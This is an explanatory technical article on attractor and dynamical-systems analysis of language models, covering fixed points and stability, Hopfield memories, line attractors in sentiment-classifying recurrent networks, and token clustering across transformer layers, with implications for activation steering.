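# Attractor and dynamical-systems analysis of language models, and what it offers for steering them

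## What makes a network a dynamical system

A dynamical system is a set of changing quantities and a rule for how they change. A pendulum is one, and so is a computer program that takes its own last output as its next input. Dynamical-systems analysis of language models applies the mathematics of such systems to the neural networks that produce text. Researchers look for states that a network's internal numbers, or its text, settle into when the rule runs for a long time. They measure how quickly a small disturbance spreads or dies out, and they test whether a push from outside can move the model from one settled state to another. These tests are of the most practical interest, because someone who knew which pushes had lasting effects could use them to control what a model writes.

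The mathematics of dynamical systems is much older than language models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), a single-author review of about 200 papers with experiments on small open models, describes two research communities that rarely meet, so machine-learning researchers often rediscover known behaviour under new names. Papers on language models also sometimes use terms from dynamical systems, especially "attractor", without the conditions that gave them their meaning.

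### Tokens, hidden states and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words such as "ing". GPT-2, a small and much-studied model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and does all further computation on such vectors. A hidden state is one of these vectors between the network's input and its output.

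In a recurrent neural network, a single hidden state holds everything the network retains from the text so far. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) gives the update as x(t) = F(x(t−1), u(t), θ), where x is the hidden state, u(t) is the input at step t, and θ is the network's weights, the numbers set during training. The network applies the same function F at every step.

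A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a separate vector for each token position and passes all of them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, and a small network then processes each position alone. The layer adds the results to the existing vectors. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

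Choosing a token from these scores is called sampling. The sampler divides every score by a number T, the temperature, raises e to the result, and rescales the values so that they add up to one. If the top token scores two points more than the runner-up, the odds between them are about 7 to 1 at T = 1 and about 55 to 1 at T = 0.5. In the limit as T approaches zero, the sampler always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding. The sampler appends the chosen token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

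### Maps, fixed points and attractors

When time moves in steps, the rule is a map, a function F that turns the present state into the next one: u(t+1) = F(u(t)). The state must be complete, meaning that the state and the rule together determine the next state or, if the system is random, the probabilities of each possible next state. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through.

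A fixed point is a state that the map leaves unchanged. A system may never be found at a fixed point if nearby states move away from it, as they do for a pencil balanced on its tip. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point. Other attractors include limit cycles, in which the system repeats the same sequence of states, and chaotic attractors, on which the motion stays bounded but never repeats. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end in it.

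The standard test for whether a fixed point is stable uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that describes how one update transforms a small change in the state. Close to the fixed point, a small disturbance d becomes approximately Jd after one step, JJd after two, and so on. Whether the disturbance grows or shrinks over many steps depends on the eigenvalues of J, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks certain directions. If all eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle (absolute value below one), every small disturbance dies away and the fixed point is stable. The test uses a circle because eigenvalues can be complex numbers, in which case the disturbance rotates as it grows or shrinks. If any eigenvalue lies outside the circle, the point is unstable. If none lie outside but at least one lies exactly on the circle, the test can't determine stability.

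The test covers only small disturbances and long-run behavior, and both limits matter for language models. For example, suppose each step of a two-coordinate system halves both coordinates and then adds ten times the old second coordinate to the first. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the point (0, 0) is stable. But a disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5) after one step and (10, 0.25) after two, and only then starts to shrink. Khona and Fiete mention large excursions of this kind in certain brain models whose only attractor is silence. Someone who saw only the first two steps would report growth. Lyapunov exponents, which average the growth of small changes along a whole trajectory, have the same problem when the trajectory is short.

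### A network with one unit

A recurrent network with a single unit and no input can illustrate most of these ideas. At each step, its state h becomes tanh(2h), where the function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. The fixed points are the three solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0, about 0.957 and about −0.957.

With one unit, the Jacobian is a single number, the slope of the map, which equals 2(1 − h²) at a fixed point. At h = 0 the slope is 2, so a small deviation doubles at each step and the point is unstable. At the two outer points the slope is about 0.17, so a small deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step and both points are attractors.

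Starting from 0.1 produces the sequence 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954, 0.957. Starting from −0.1 produces the same numbers with a minus sign. Every positive starting value leads to 0.957 and every negative one to −0.957, so the unstable point at 0 is the boundary between the two basins.

If the unit is resting at 0.957 and a push subtracts 0.5, the state drops to 0.457 and then climbs through 0.723, 0.895, 0.946 and 0.956. After five or six steps, the effect of the push has almost disappeared. If the push subtracts 1 instead, the state lands at −0.043, barely past the boundary, and then moves through −0.085, −0.168, −0.324, −0.570 and −0.815 towards −0.957, where it stays permanently even though the push lasted only one step. The effect of a push is therefore not proportional to its size. Near the boundary, a tiny difference can decide the outcome. Subtracting 0.95 leaves the state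 at 0.0075, from which it climbs back in about ten steps, while subtracting 0.96 flips it permanently. Activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs, would benefit a good deal if language models had boundaries of this kind in known places.

Inputs change the map, so they can also change its fixed points and basins. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) defines both only "for a given input", writing a fixed point as x* = f(x*, u) with u held constant. In the one-unit network, an input can enter as a number added inside the tanh. An input of −0.6 for a single step moves the state from 0.957 to 0.866, and the state then recovers. But under a constant input of −0.6, the positive fixed point no longer exists. The state falls slowly, crosses zero at the twelfth step,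 and stays negative even if the input then stops.

The weight matters just as much. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019) analyses the more general unit tanh(wx + b). When b = 0, the slope at zero is w. For w between 0 and 1, zero is the only fixed point and attracts every starting value. As w rises past 1, zero becomes unstable and two stable fixed points appear on either side. Such a qualitative change in long-run behaviour is called a bifurcation. When w = −2, the unit has a limit cycle, alternating forever between 0.957 and −0.957 and returning to this pattern after a small push.

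### Attractors as memory

The idea that attractors could do useful computation goes back mainly to Hopfield (1982), *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. Hopfield built a network of units that are either on or off and treated each memory as a stable state of the whole network. To set the connection between each pair of units, the storage rule adds 1 for every stored pattern in which both are on or both are off, and subtracts 1 for every pattern in which they differ. Units then update one at a time, in random order, each switching on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and off if it falls below.

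Hopfield showed why this process comes to rest. When the connections are symmetric, so that unit i affects unit j as strongly as j affects i, the network has a quantity, similar to physical energy, that no update can raise. The network settles when switching any single unit would no longer lower this energy. If it starts close to a stored pattern, such as from a damaged or incomplete version, it usually ends in the pattern itself. The network can therefore retrieve a memory from part of its content, without an address.

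How reliably the network recalls a pattern depends on the basins of attraction, which Hopfield measured. In networks of 30 units with five stored patterns, about 85 per cent of random starts ended in a stored pattern, 5 per cent ended very near one, and 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. The network reached the nearest memory more than 90 per cent of the time when the start differed from it in at most five units, and 20 per cent of the time when it differed in twelve. Recall broke down when the number of patterns went much beyond 0.15 times the number of units. The energy argument requires symmetry. In random asymmetric networks, Hopfield saw an occasional two-state cycle and some chaotic wandering around one state, although stable states were still the most common outcome.

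The paper names Little, Shaw and Roney as predecessors who had worked with on/off neurons that update at the same time, but Hopfield's version made the principle widely known. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) credits Hopfield with an associative memory that can store and reconstruct images and other patterns.

A Hopfield network's storage rule creates its attractors by design. Nobody designs attractors into a language model, so researchers have to find out whether it has any, and the answer depends on what they iterate.

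### Four ways to iterate a language model

Training is a dynamical system with the weights as its state, but the subject here is how a model behaves once its weights are fixed. Such a model still involves several repeated processes. For each one, it matters whether the rule stays the same, whether the space of possible states is fixed, and whether the process runs long enough for its long-run behaviour to be meaningful.

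| What repeats | Same rule at every step? | Fixed state space? | Long enough? | Can it have a strict attractor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network over words | Only under a constant input | Yes | Yes | Yes, for that input |
| Transformer over layers | No, each layer has its own weights | Yes, for a given prompt | No, about 6 to 100 steps | No |
| Generation over tokens | Yes, with random choices | No, the text grows | Often | Only in a reduced description |
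| Internal states fed back | Yes, if the same block runs each time | Yes, if the number of positions is constant | Yes | Yes |

**Recurrent networks** come closest to the textbook case. They differ from it only in that their input, text, keeps changing, so in effect a different map acts at each word. Pascanu and colleagues handle this by splitting the update into a constant map, which is the network without input, and a shift that depends on the current word. The constant map has ordinary attractors and basins. A word can leave the state inside its basin or push it out, as the two pushes did in the one-unit example. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain circuits, which always receive signals from elsewhere. Khona and Fiete accept a circuit as "effectively autonomous" over periods when its inputs are steady and do not favour some candidate attractor states over others. By that standard,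 we can speak of a recurrent network's attractors as long as we specify the input.

**The layers of a transformer** are harder to treat as a dynamical system. The update from layer to layer is x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ)), with a different f in every layer. This resembles Euler's method, which follows a differential equation in small time steps, and the resemblance is one reason mathematicians took an interest in such networks. But the differences between layers are a serious obstacle, because a state that the tenth layer leaves unchanged need not be a fixed point of the eleventh. The process also stops after 6 to about 100 layers, by Farid's count, so definitions based on what "eventually" happens don't apply. Farid concludes that attractors and Lyapunov exponents must be replaced here by finite-time versions.

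Some papers use the word "attractor" more loosely. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) starts from the observation that prompts about one concept, such as the Python programming language, produce internal states that lie close together, however differently the prompts are worded. The paper conjectures that the layers "may be acting like a dynamical system" which maps related inputs to nearby regions. This effect is measurable and may be useful, but it is not an attractor in the strict sense, because there are no further layers to show whether the states stay where they are.

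**Generation** uses the same weights at every step and can run for thousands of steps, but its state is the whole text so far. Because the text grows with every token, the process can never return to an earlier state. When a model writes the same sentence over and over, only the most recent part of the state repeats. Farid also points out that statements about loops and attractors in generation concern a projection of the state onto recent tokens.

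One remedy is to limit the state to a window of fixed length. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) describe generation as a map on the hidden states of the last L tokens, where each step drops the oldest and appends a new one. This gives a fixed state space, but it applies only once the window is full. They measure just the hidden state of the newest token, a small part of the window, and call its path from step to step a horizontal trajectory, in contrast to the vertical one that a single token traces through the layers.

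A model that decodes greedily from a finite window of tokens must eventually repeat itself. Each window determines the next, and there are finitely many windows, so one must eventually recur, and the process cycles from then on. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are more than 10^4,600 possible windows, so this guarantee has no practical use, and a cycle that appears after a few dozen tokens needs another explanation.

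Random sampling weakens the notion of an attractor further. At any temperature above zero, every token has some probability of being chosen unless the sampler first discards the unlikely ones, so no loop is certain to hold the process. Hopfield already remarked that memories are no longer absolutely stable under noise. The process can still have metastable states, which last very long but are not permanent. Khona and Fiete likewise keep the word attractor for noisy systems if the state tends to flow towards a region and then stays around it for extended periods.

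Another shortcut is to treat the residual stream at one layer as the whole state. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) does this when it models one step of generation as a map from the space of that layer's vectors to itself. It posits two basins, one for the correct continuation and one for the hallucinated (invented) one. Its evidence is that corruption at a single step derailed a correct answer in 87.5 per cent of cases, while correction at layer 20 succeeded in at most 29.2 per cent, against a baseline of 10.4 per cent. This asymmetry does not establish that the basins exist. Attention at the next step also draws on the vectors at every earlier position, so the same vector at one layer can lead to different continuations. The damage might also last simply because a wrong token remains part of the input at every later step, which can prolong its effect even if the hidden state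 has no tendency to return to a particular region.

**Feeding internal states back** removes most of these obstacles. Some transformers, known as looped or recurrent-depth models, run the same block of layers many times before they produce a token. For a given prompt, each pass then applies the same rule to vectors of a fixed size, and an experimenter can run the loop long enough to see where the vectors go. A related procedure feeds back the probability-weighted average of the token vectors instead of picking one token. According to Farid, this makes generation a continuous, deterministic map, which standard tools can handle. If transformers have strict attractors, these are the natural places to look, but the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

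### When the word "attractor" applies

In a review, Farid grades each correspondence between a concept and a process as proved, measured or conjectured. Farid classes basins of attraction in generation, meaning prompts that do or do not fall into loops, as a conjecture, and found no studies of limit cycles over the layers of a transformer.

The word attractor fits where someone has shown that nearby trajectories approach a set of states and return to it after a small disturbance. Without that evidence, a recurring end state is an attractor-like pattern. The distinction matters for intervention because the same end state can recur for different reasons. For example, a conversation may drift to the same subject in every run because its opening instructions favour that subject at each step. Changing the instructions would then be enough to stop the drift, and there would be no boundary of an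 attractor's basin to cross.

Neuroscientists have shown that the stricter standard can be met. Khona and Fiete list the signatures to look for in a real, noisy system: the states concentrate in a small part of the space, return to it after a perturbation, and stay there for a long time without outside help. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (2022) reports that experimenters have run the perturbation test in rodents. They used light to disturb the neural activity that bridges a delay between a cue and a response, and the activity proved stable.

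The equivalent experiment on a language model is easier, because it only requires changing a sentence or altering a vector, then running enough further steps to see where the run ends. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) applies controlled disturbances to loops in which a model's output becomes its next input, to estimate how robustly a run stays in its basin. With random sampling, the experiment also needs a control condition, because two undisturbed runs from the same start can end differently by chance. The rate at which this happens is called the stochastic floor. Disturbed runs have to switch basins more often than this before the switching counts as an effect of the disturbance.

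## Fixed points and line attractors in recurrent networks

A recurrent network that processes text has hundreds of units, so finding its fixed points takes a numerical search rather than the hand calculation that works for a one-unit network. Most researchers use the search method from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012). Applying it to networks that classify text has produced a fairly complete account of how they turn words into a classification, including an experiment in which removing part of the mechanism removed the corresponding ability.

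### Searching for fixed points

Holding the input constant and running the network until it settles finds only stable fixed points. It misses saddle points, which attract nearby states along most directions and repel them along one or a few. Saddles are worth finding because they lie on the boundaries between basins of attraction.

Sussillo and Barak turned the search into a minimisation problem. For a network that moves in discrete steps, the quantity to minimise is

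q(h) = ½ ‖h − F(h, x)‖²

where h is the hidden state, x is the constant input and F is the network's update. This is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step. It equals zero at every fixed point, stable or not. An optimiser that lowers q can therefore arrive at a saddle even though the network itself would move away from it.

The researcher runs the trained network on its normal task, records its hidden states, and uses several hundred or several thousand of them as starting points for the search. This keeps the search in the region the network uses. From each starting point, the optimiser adjusts h, holding the weights and input constant, until q stops falling. The researcher then keeps the states where q is almost zero (a typical threshold is 10⁻⁸) and computes the Jacobian at each.

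Each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian can then be converted into a memory time. A deviation along the corresponding direction shrinks by the factor λ at every step, so a fraction λᵗ is left after t steps. Setting this equal to e^(−t/τ) gives a memory time of τ = 1/|ln|λ||. For λ = 0.99, τ is about 100 steps, or 100 tokens in a network that reads text. About 37 per cent of the deviation remains after 100 steps and 5 per cent after 300. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a memory time of only 1.4 steps, and one of 0.999 gives about 1,000.

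Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that had learned to store three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three signs. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test the saddles' role, Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle, until a slightly stronger pulse carried it across to the other memory. Nobody had designed these saddles, and some pairs of memories had more than one between them.

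### Slow points

A fixed point holds its state forever, which few tasks require. At a slow point, q is small but not zero, so the state drifts, though too slowly to matter during the task. For example, a constant input of −0.6 removes the one-unit network's positive fixed point, but the falling state still slows to steps of about 0.034 near 0.74, where q has a local minimum. Sussillo and Barak call such a place the ghost of a fixed point.

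Sussillo and Barak found many slow points in a network of 100 units that had learned to output the average of its last two input pulses. This task requires storing two numbers, which an engineer might do with a plane of fixed points. The trained network instead had a plane of slow points with just two true fixed points. The state drifted along this plane over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, much longer than a normal trial of about 30 seconds. When they added random noise to the weights, the drift became faster, but the network still did its task with a mean squared error below 0.01. Later papers generally use "fixed point" for slow points too, and the fixed points in the rest of this section are approximate in this sense.

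### The sentiment line attractor

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify texts as positive or negative. One was a plain ("vanilla") network. The other three, the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate network, have learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The texts were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Each network processes a text word by word, then classifies it using the readout, a weighted sum of the entries in its final hidden state.

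The main example is an LSTM trained to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Its individual units show no interpretable pattern, but two or three directions account for about 90 per cent of the variance in its hidden states. A search with the input set to zero found about 500 fixed points. They lay along a single curve aligned with the readout, from strongly negative predictions to strongly positive ones.

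This is a line attractor, a continuous line of nearly stable states that can store a running total. When the researchers started the network from random states of the kind it normally visits and gave it no input, it nearly stopped changing within a few steps. The eigenvalues at each fixed point are consistent with this. Disturbances in nearly all directions fade quickly, but the slowest direction, which points along the line, has a memory time of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two have memory times of about 100. An average Yelp review is about 175 words long. By the formula above, 84 per cent of a push along the slowest direction remains after 175 steps, compared with 17 per cent for a memory time of 100 tokens. With no input, the network therefore meets the strict definition of an attractor, except that its position along the line slowly decays.

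The linear approximation also describes what each word does. A word x shifts the state by approximately Bx, where B is the matrix of derivatives of the update with respect to the input. After k further steps, what remains of the shift is

λ₁ᵏ r₁(ℓ₁·Bx) + λ₂ᵏ r₂(ℓ₂·Bx) + …

with one term for each eigenvalue. The vector ℓ picks out how much of the shift falls into a given mode, meaning a pattern of activity that grows or decays at its own rate, and r is the direction in which that part appears. For the slowest mode, λ is close to 1, so it hardly matters when the word occurred. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed ℓ₁·Bx for many words. Positive words gave values of one sign, negative words gave values of the other, and neutral words gave values near zero. The direction r₁ ran along the line. In other words, the network adds up positive and negative words, and its position on the line is the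 total so far.

The linear approximation around the nearest fixed point predicts the network's next state with an error of about 10 per cent. That error is relative to the length of the whole state vector, and one word usually changes only a small part of the vector, so the error relative to the change could be much larger. The errors accumulate over a whole review, and the linearised LSTM classifies much worse than the original. The researchers also trained a linear model from scratch, and it came within about 3 per cent of the LSTM. A linear rule can therefore do most of the task, but linearising this LSTM doesn't recover a good one.

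It is not very surprising that the networks learned to count words, because counting words almost solves the task. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order, scored 93.4 per cent on Yelp, compared with 95.1 for the LSTM and 95.8 for the GRU. On IMDB it beat all four networks in the study.

### What "not" and "very" do

Counting positive and negative words can't explain how a network handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the missing mechanism in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. They first shuffled the words of every test review. Accuracy fell by about 4 per cent, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model, so the network had been using word order.

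To see how, they invented a small language with five sentiment words, worth from −2 to +2, and two modifiers. One, like "extremely", doubled the value of the next word. The other, like "not", flipped the sign of the next four words' values. A GRU trained to keep the running total again had a line attractor. The modifiers pushed the state off the line, whereas sentiment words moved it along the line. Away from the line, the same word produced a different shift, because the matrix B depends on the state. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", matching the number of words each modifier affects.

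To find which words the network treats as modifiers in real reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much B changed after each of the 10,000 most common words. Most words changed it little, but some changed it a lot, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning". After a modifier, the state returned to the line within 5 to 10 tokens, and the modifier's effect on later words faded as it did so. A plane captured 96 per cent of the variance in these movements away from the line. Along the plane's two axes, the movements decayed with average memory times of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens.

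To test whether the network needs the sideways movement to process modifiers, the researchers removed it. In the invented language, deleting a single fast-decaying mode from the state after "extremely" eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and deleting a pair of modes did the same for "not". For the GRU trained on Yelp, they removed the part of the state that lay in three modifier directions at every step of every test review. Accuracy dropped to the level of shuffled text, while removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

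Random directions are a rather weak control, because in a high-dimensional space they usually capture little of the state's variation. Removing three other directions along which the state varies as much as it does along the modifier directions would have been a stricter comparison. The specificity of the damage is more convincing. In the example sentences, "not" and "extremely" lost their influence, while the network still counted positive and negative words as before. This is good causal evidence that the network needs the modifier directions to handle context, and it is much stronger than a correlation between hidden states and word types.

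A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. The GRU's learned starting state lies off the line attractor, in a region where words have a larger effect, as they do after "extremely". The first words of a review therefore get extra weight. Removing this offset lowered test accuracy by 0.17 per cent, or 68 reviews, whereas removing two random directions from the starting state had no effect.

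Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also used their findings to improve a bag-of-words classifier. They added modifiers whose influence decays exponentially, and extra weight for the beginnings and ends of reviews. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84. The result suggests that the analysis had found most of what makes the GRU more accurate. It also means that a much simpler model can nearly replace the GRU for this task.

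For steering, these results imply that the direction of a push can matter more than its size. A push along the line shifts the verdict and persists for most of a review, while a sideways push fades within about ten tokens but changes what the words read in that time contribute. Neither push has to move the state across a basin boundary. Because the states along the line are all nearly stable, a push half as large should move the verdict roughly half as far, whereas in the one-unit network the outcome depended on which side of zero the state landed.

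### How the classes shape the attractor

For sentiment classification with two classes, the attractor is a line. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied tasks with more classes in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*. They began with artificial texts whose vocabulary was one evidence word per class and a neutral word. The correct class was the one whose evidence word appeared most often. With three classes, more than 97 per cent of the variance in the hidden states lay in a plane, and the states filled an equilateral triangle. Each evidence word pushed the state towards one corner, and the corner nearest to the final state determined the answer. In networks trained on news articles in three categories, the triangle was less regular. A word like "football" moved the state far towards the sports corner, while most words hardly moved it.

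Three classes give a two-dimensional triangle because only the differences between the class scores affect the answer. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A network that chooses among N classes therefore needs to track N − 1 numbers, which for N = 2 gives the single line found in sentiment networks. Aitken and colleagues confirmed this rule on artificial texts with up to ten classes. The linearised dynamics also fit the rule, with two slow modes for three classes and three for four.

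Relations between the classes can change the number of dimensions. Networks that predicted star ratings had a plane for both three and five classes. Its axes corresponded roughly to how positive a word is and how intense it is, so "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor". When a text could carry several labels at once, each label required its own yes-or-no decision, so the network had to track the total evidence for each one, using N numbers instead of N − 1.

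| Task | What the network must track | Shape of the attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | One difference in score | Line |
| Three news categories | Two differences | Triangle |
| Four news categories | Three differences | Tetrahedron |
| Three or five stars | Sentiment and intensity | Plane |
| Two independent emotion labels | Two separate totals | Square |

These shapes can be predicted from the training texts. Aitken and colleagues counted how often each word appeared in each class and calculated how many independent patterns the counts contained. They found two for three news categories and two for star ratings, matching the dimension of the attractor in both cases. However, strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, can reduce the attractor's dimension, and weak regularisation can increase it. For the emotion labels, the match between real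 and artificial texts depended on first balancing the number of examples per class.

### Do different networks share the same fixed points?

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether all networks trained on the same task have the same fixed points. If so, one analysis would serve for all of them. They used three small tasks without text: the three-bit memory, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. For each task they trained 2,880 networks, covering 96 combinations of architecture, activation function, size and regularisation, with 30 random starts for each combination.

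They measured how well a linear transformation could align the hidden states of two networks. By this measure, networks differed systematically by architecture, and an untrained network could even be more similar to a trained one than two trained networks with different activation functions were to each other. They also compared the networks without using exact positions, by drawing each network's fixed points as a graph with arrows from each unstable point to the places where nearby states end up. For the three-bit memory, the graphs were very similar across all architectures. For the noisy signals, every architecture had an approximate line attractor, but the vanilla networks stored the sum in one mode with an eigenvalue near 1, while the gated networks spread it over many modes.

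The graph comparison works only between networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded networks with an unusual number. These were fewer than 10 per cent of the networks, but they were the most likely to be exceptions. Among the sentiment networks, the vanilla network trained on Yelp was also an exception because it showed an unstable oscillation.

Other studies disagree about how far the similarity goes. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), various networks learned to store a circular quantity, such as a compass direction. All of them had a surface of slowly changing states, which made them approximate continuous attractors. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several types of solution for each task it examined. Some of the differences, which corresponded to different dynamical structures, appeared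 only when the networks faced conditions outside their training. Two networks with equal accuracy on familiar inputs may therefore need separate analyses, especially to predict how each responds to an unusual perturbation.

### Changing inputs

All the fixed points described so far are defined for a constant input, usually zero, but text supplies a new word at every step. Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero for tasks with brief pulses because the network spends most of its time between them. This justification does not carry over directly to text. The sentiment researchers repeated their linearisation with the average word vector as input instead of zero and got the same results, but in their networks the average was almost exactly zero. The method probably worked because most words in a review are nearly neutral, so the state is rarely far from where it would be with no input.

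Fixed-point analysis can miss how a network handles modifier words. The hidden states that follow "not" and "very" lie away from the fixed points, and this displacement was barely visible in the two directions that explained most of the variance. An analysis could therefore account for about 90 per cent of the variance and still leave out the mechanism behind "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found this mechanism only after they stopped linearising around fixed points and measured the network's response to words at the displaced states.

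A changing input causes less trouble when a network settles quickly. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines an image classifier called the Continuous Thought Machine, whose fixed point moves at every step. Each step typically shrinks the state's deviation from the fixed point to about 15 per cent of its previous size, so the state lands close to the latest fixed point and follows one step behind as it moves. In a line attractor, by contrast, the slowest direction would take about 1,000 tokens to settle, so the state depends on the whole history of words.

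Researchers also dispute how much a linear approximation can describe. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the threshold for calling a point slow is subjective, that linearisation is not valid around slow points, and that a linear approximation around one fixed point cannot cover a region containing several fixed points or a cycle. Sussillo and Barak had claimed only that the approximation holds at distances where the linear effect outweighs both the drift and the curvature. They tested this by replacing the averaging network with a series of linear systems, always using the one from the nearest slow point. The mean squared errors for the two stored values were 0.074 and 0.0067. The approximation was therefore useful for that network over a single transition, which is less than describing the whole system.

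### Larger recurrent models and generation

The text networks in these studies are all classifiers that choose from a short list of labels. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) extends the analysis to networks that classify user requests into seven categories, and finds both stable points and saddles. Looped transformers are closer to modern language models. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that the internal states of one of them, Huginn, tend to approach fixed points as the loop continues.

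State-space models are the main recurrent alternative to transformers for language. In their simplest form, each layer updates its state by h(t) = Ah(t−1) + Bx(t). This update is linear, so finding its fixed points requires no search. As Farid notes, the eigenvalues of A are parameters of the architecture, and designers place them to control memory and stability. If they all lie inside the unit circle, each constant input has exactly one fixed point, which attracts every starting state. The same holds for stacked layers, because once the first layer settles, it sends a constant signal to the second, which then settles too. These models can therefore keep information in slowly decaying modes, but they have no separate basins to switch between while the input stays constant. Newer versions, such as Mamba, let the current input change A, so how long the state retains information can differ from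 token to token. There seem to be no fixed-point studies yet of large trained models of this kind.

Text generation differs even more from these experiments. A sentiment network gives one answer after the last word, and that answer never becomes an input. In generation, each output token becomes the next input, so even a state-space model with a single fixed point for each constant input could fall into a loop. Aitken and colleagues also write that adding up evidence cannot by itself solve language modelling or translation, though it may be part of the solution. With 50,000 possible next tokens, their N − 1 rule would allow up to 49,999 dimensions, far more than most hidden states have, so it would place no useful limit on the shape of an attractor.

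## Convergence of tokens and prompts across transformer layers

A recurrent network has one hidden state, so that state is what converges when the network settles. A transformer keeps a vector for every token position, so "convergence" across its layers can mean two things. The vectors of the tokens within one text may draw closer, or different prompts about one subject, such as two questions about *The Lord of the Rings*, may arrive at similar vectors. Neither implies the other. The tokens within each text could merge into a single point that differs from text to text, and two prompts could have nearly the same vector at their last position while the other tokens in each prompt stay far apart.

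### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Most of the mathematical results concern tokens within one text. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens as particles that move as they pass through the layers. Each token is a point on a sphere, which stands in for layer normalisation, a step that rescales token vectors to a standard length. The layer number becomes a continuous time t, and token i moves according to

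dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ), where aᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩)

The inner product ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The second formula, a softmax, turns the cosines into attention weights that add up to one, so the sum in the first formula is a weighted average of all the tokens. Pᵢ removes the part of this average that is perpendicular to the sphere's surface at token i, and the rest moves the token along the surface towards the average. β is an inverse temperature. At β = 0 all tokens have equal weight, and as β rises, each token's average depends more on the tokens closest to it.

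This model is much simpler than a real transformer. It has one attention operation per layer instead of many in parallel, and it leaves out the small network that processes each position separately. Real models also have learned query, key and value matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to which, and the value matrix determines what one token passes to another. Geshkovski and colleagues mostly replace all three with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and keep them constant across layers. Tokens attract each other in this model because the value matrix is the identity. If it were minus the identity, every token would move away from the weighted average. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that with constant weights, the shape the tokens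 approach depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix. In its simulations with random matrices, tokens still formed clusters much like those in the identity case.

Under these assumptions, the tokens eventually gather at a single point for any β in three or more dimensions, from almost every starting arrangement. If the number of dimensions is at least the number of tokens, they approach the point exponentially fast. The point can lie anywhere on the sphere, so the possible end states form a continuous set, like the states along a line attractor. A token displaced from the others rejoins them, but the tokens don't return to their original point if a disturbance rotates them all together.

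### Clusters that last

A model in which all tokens become identical would be useless for language, because every position would lead to the same prediction. Geshkovski and colleagues resolve this problem with a second time scale. The tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge in pairs much more slowly.

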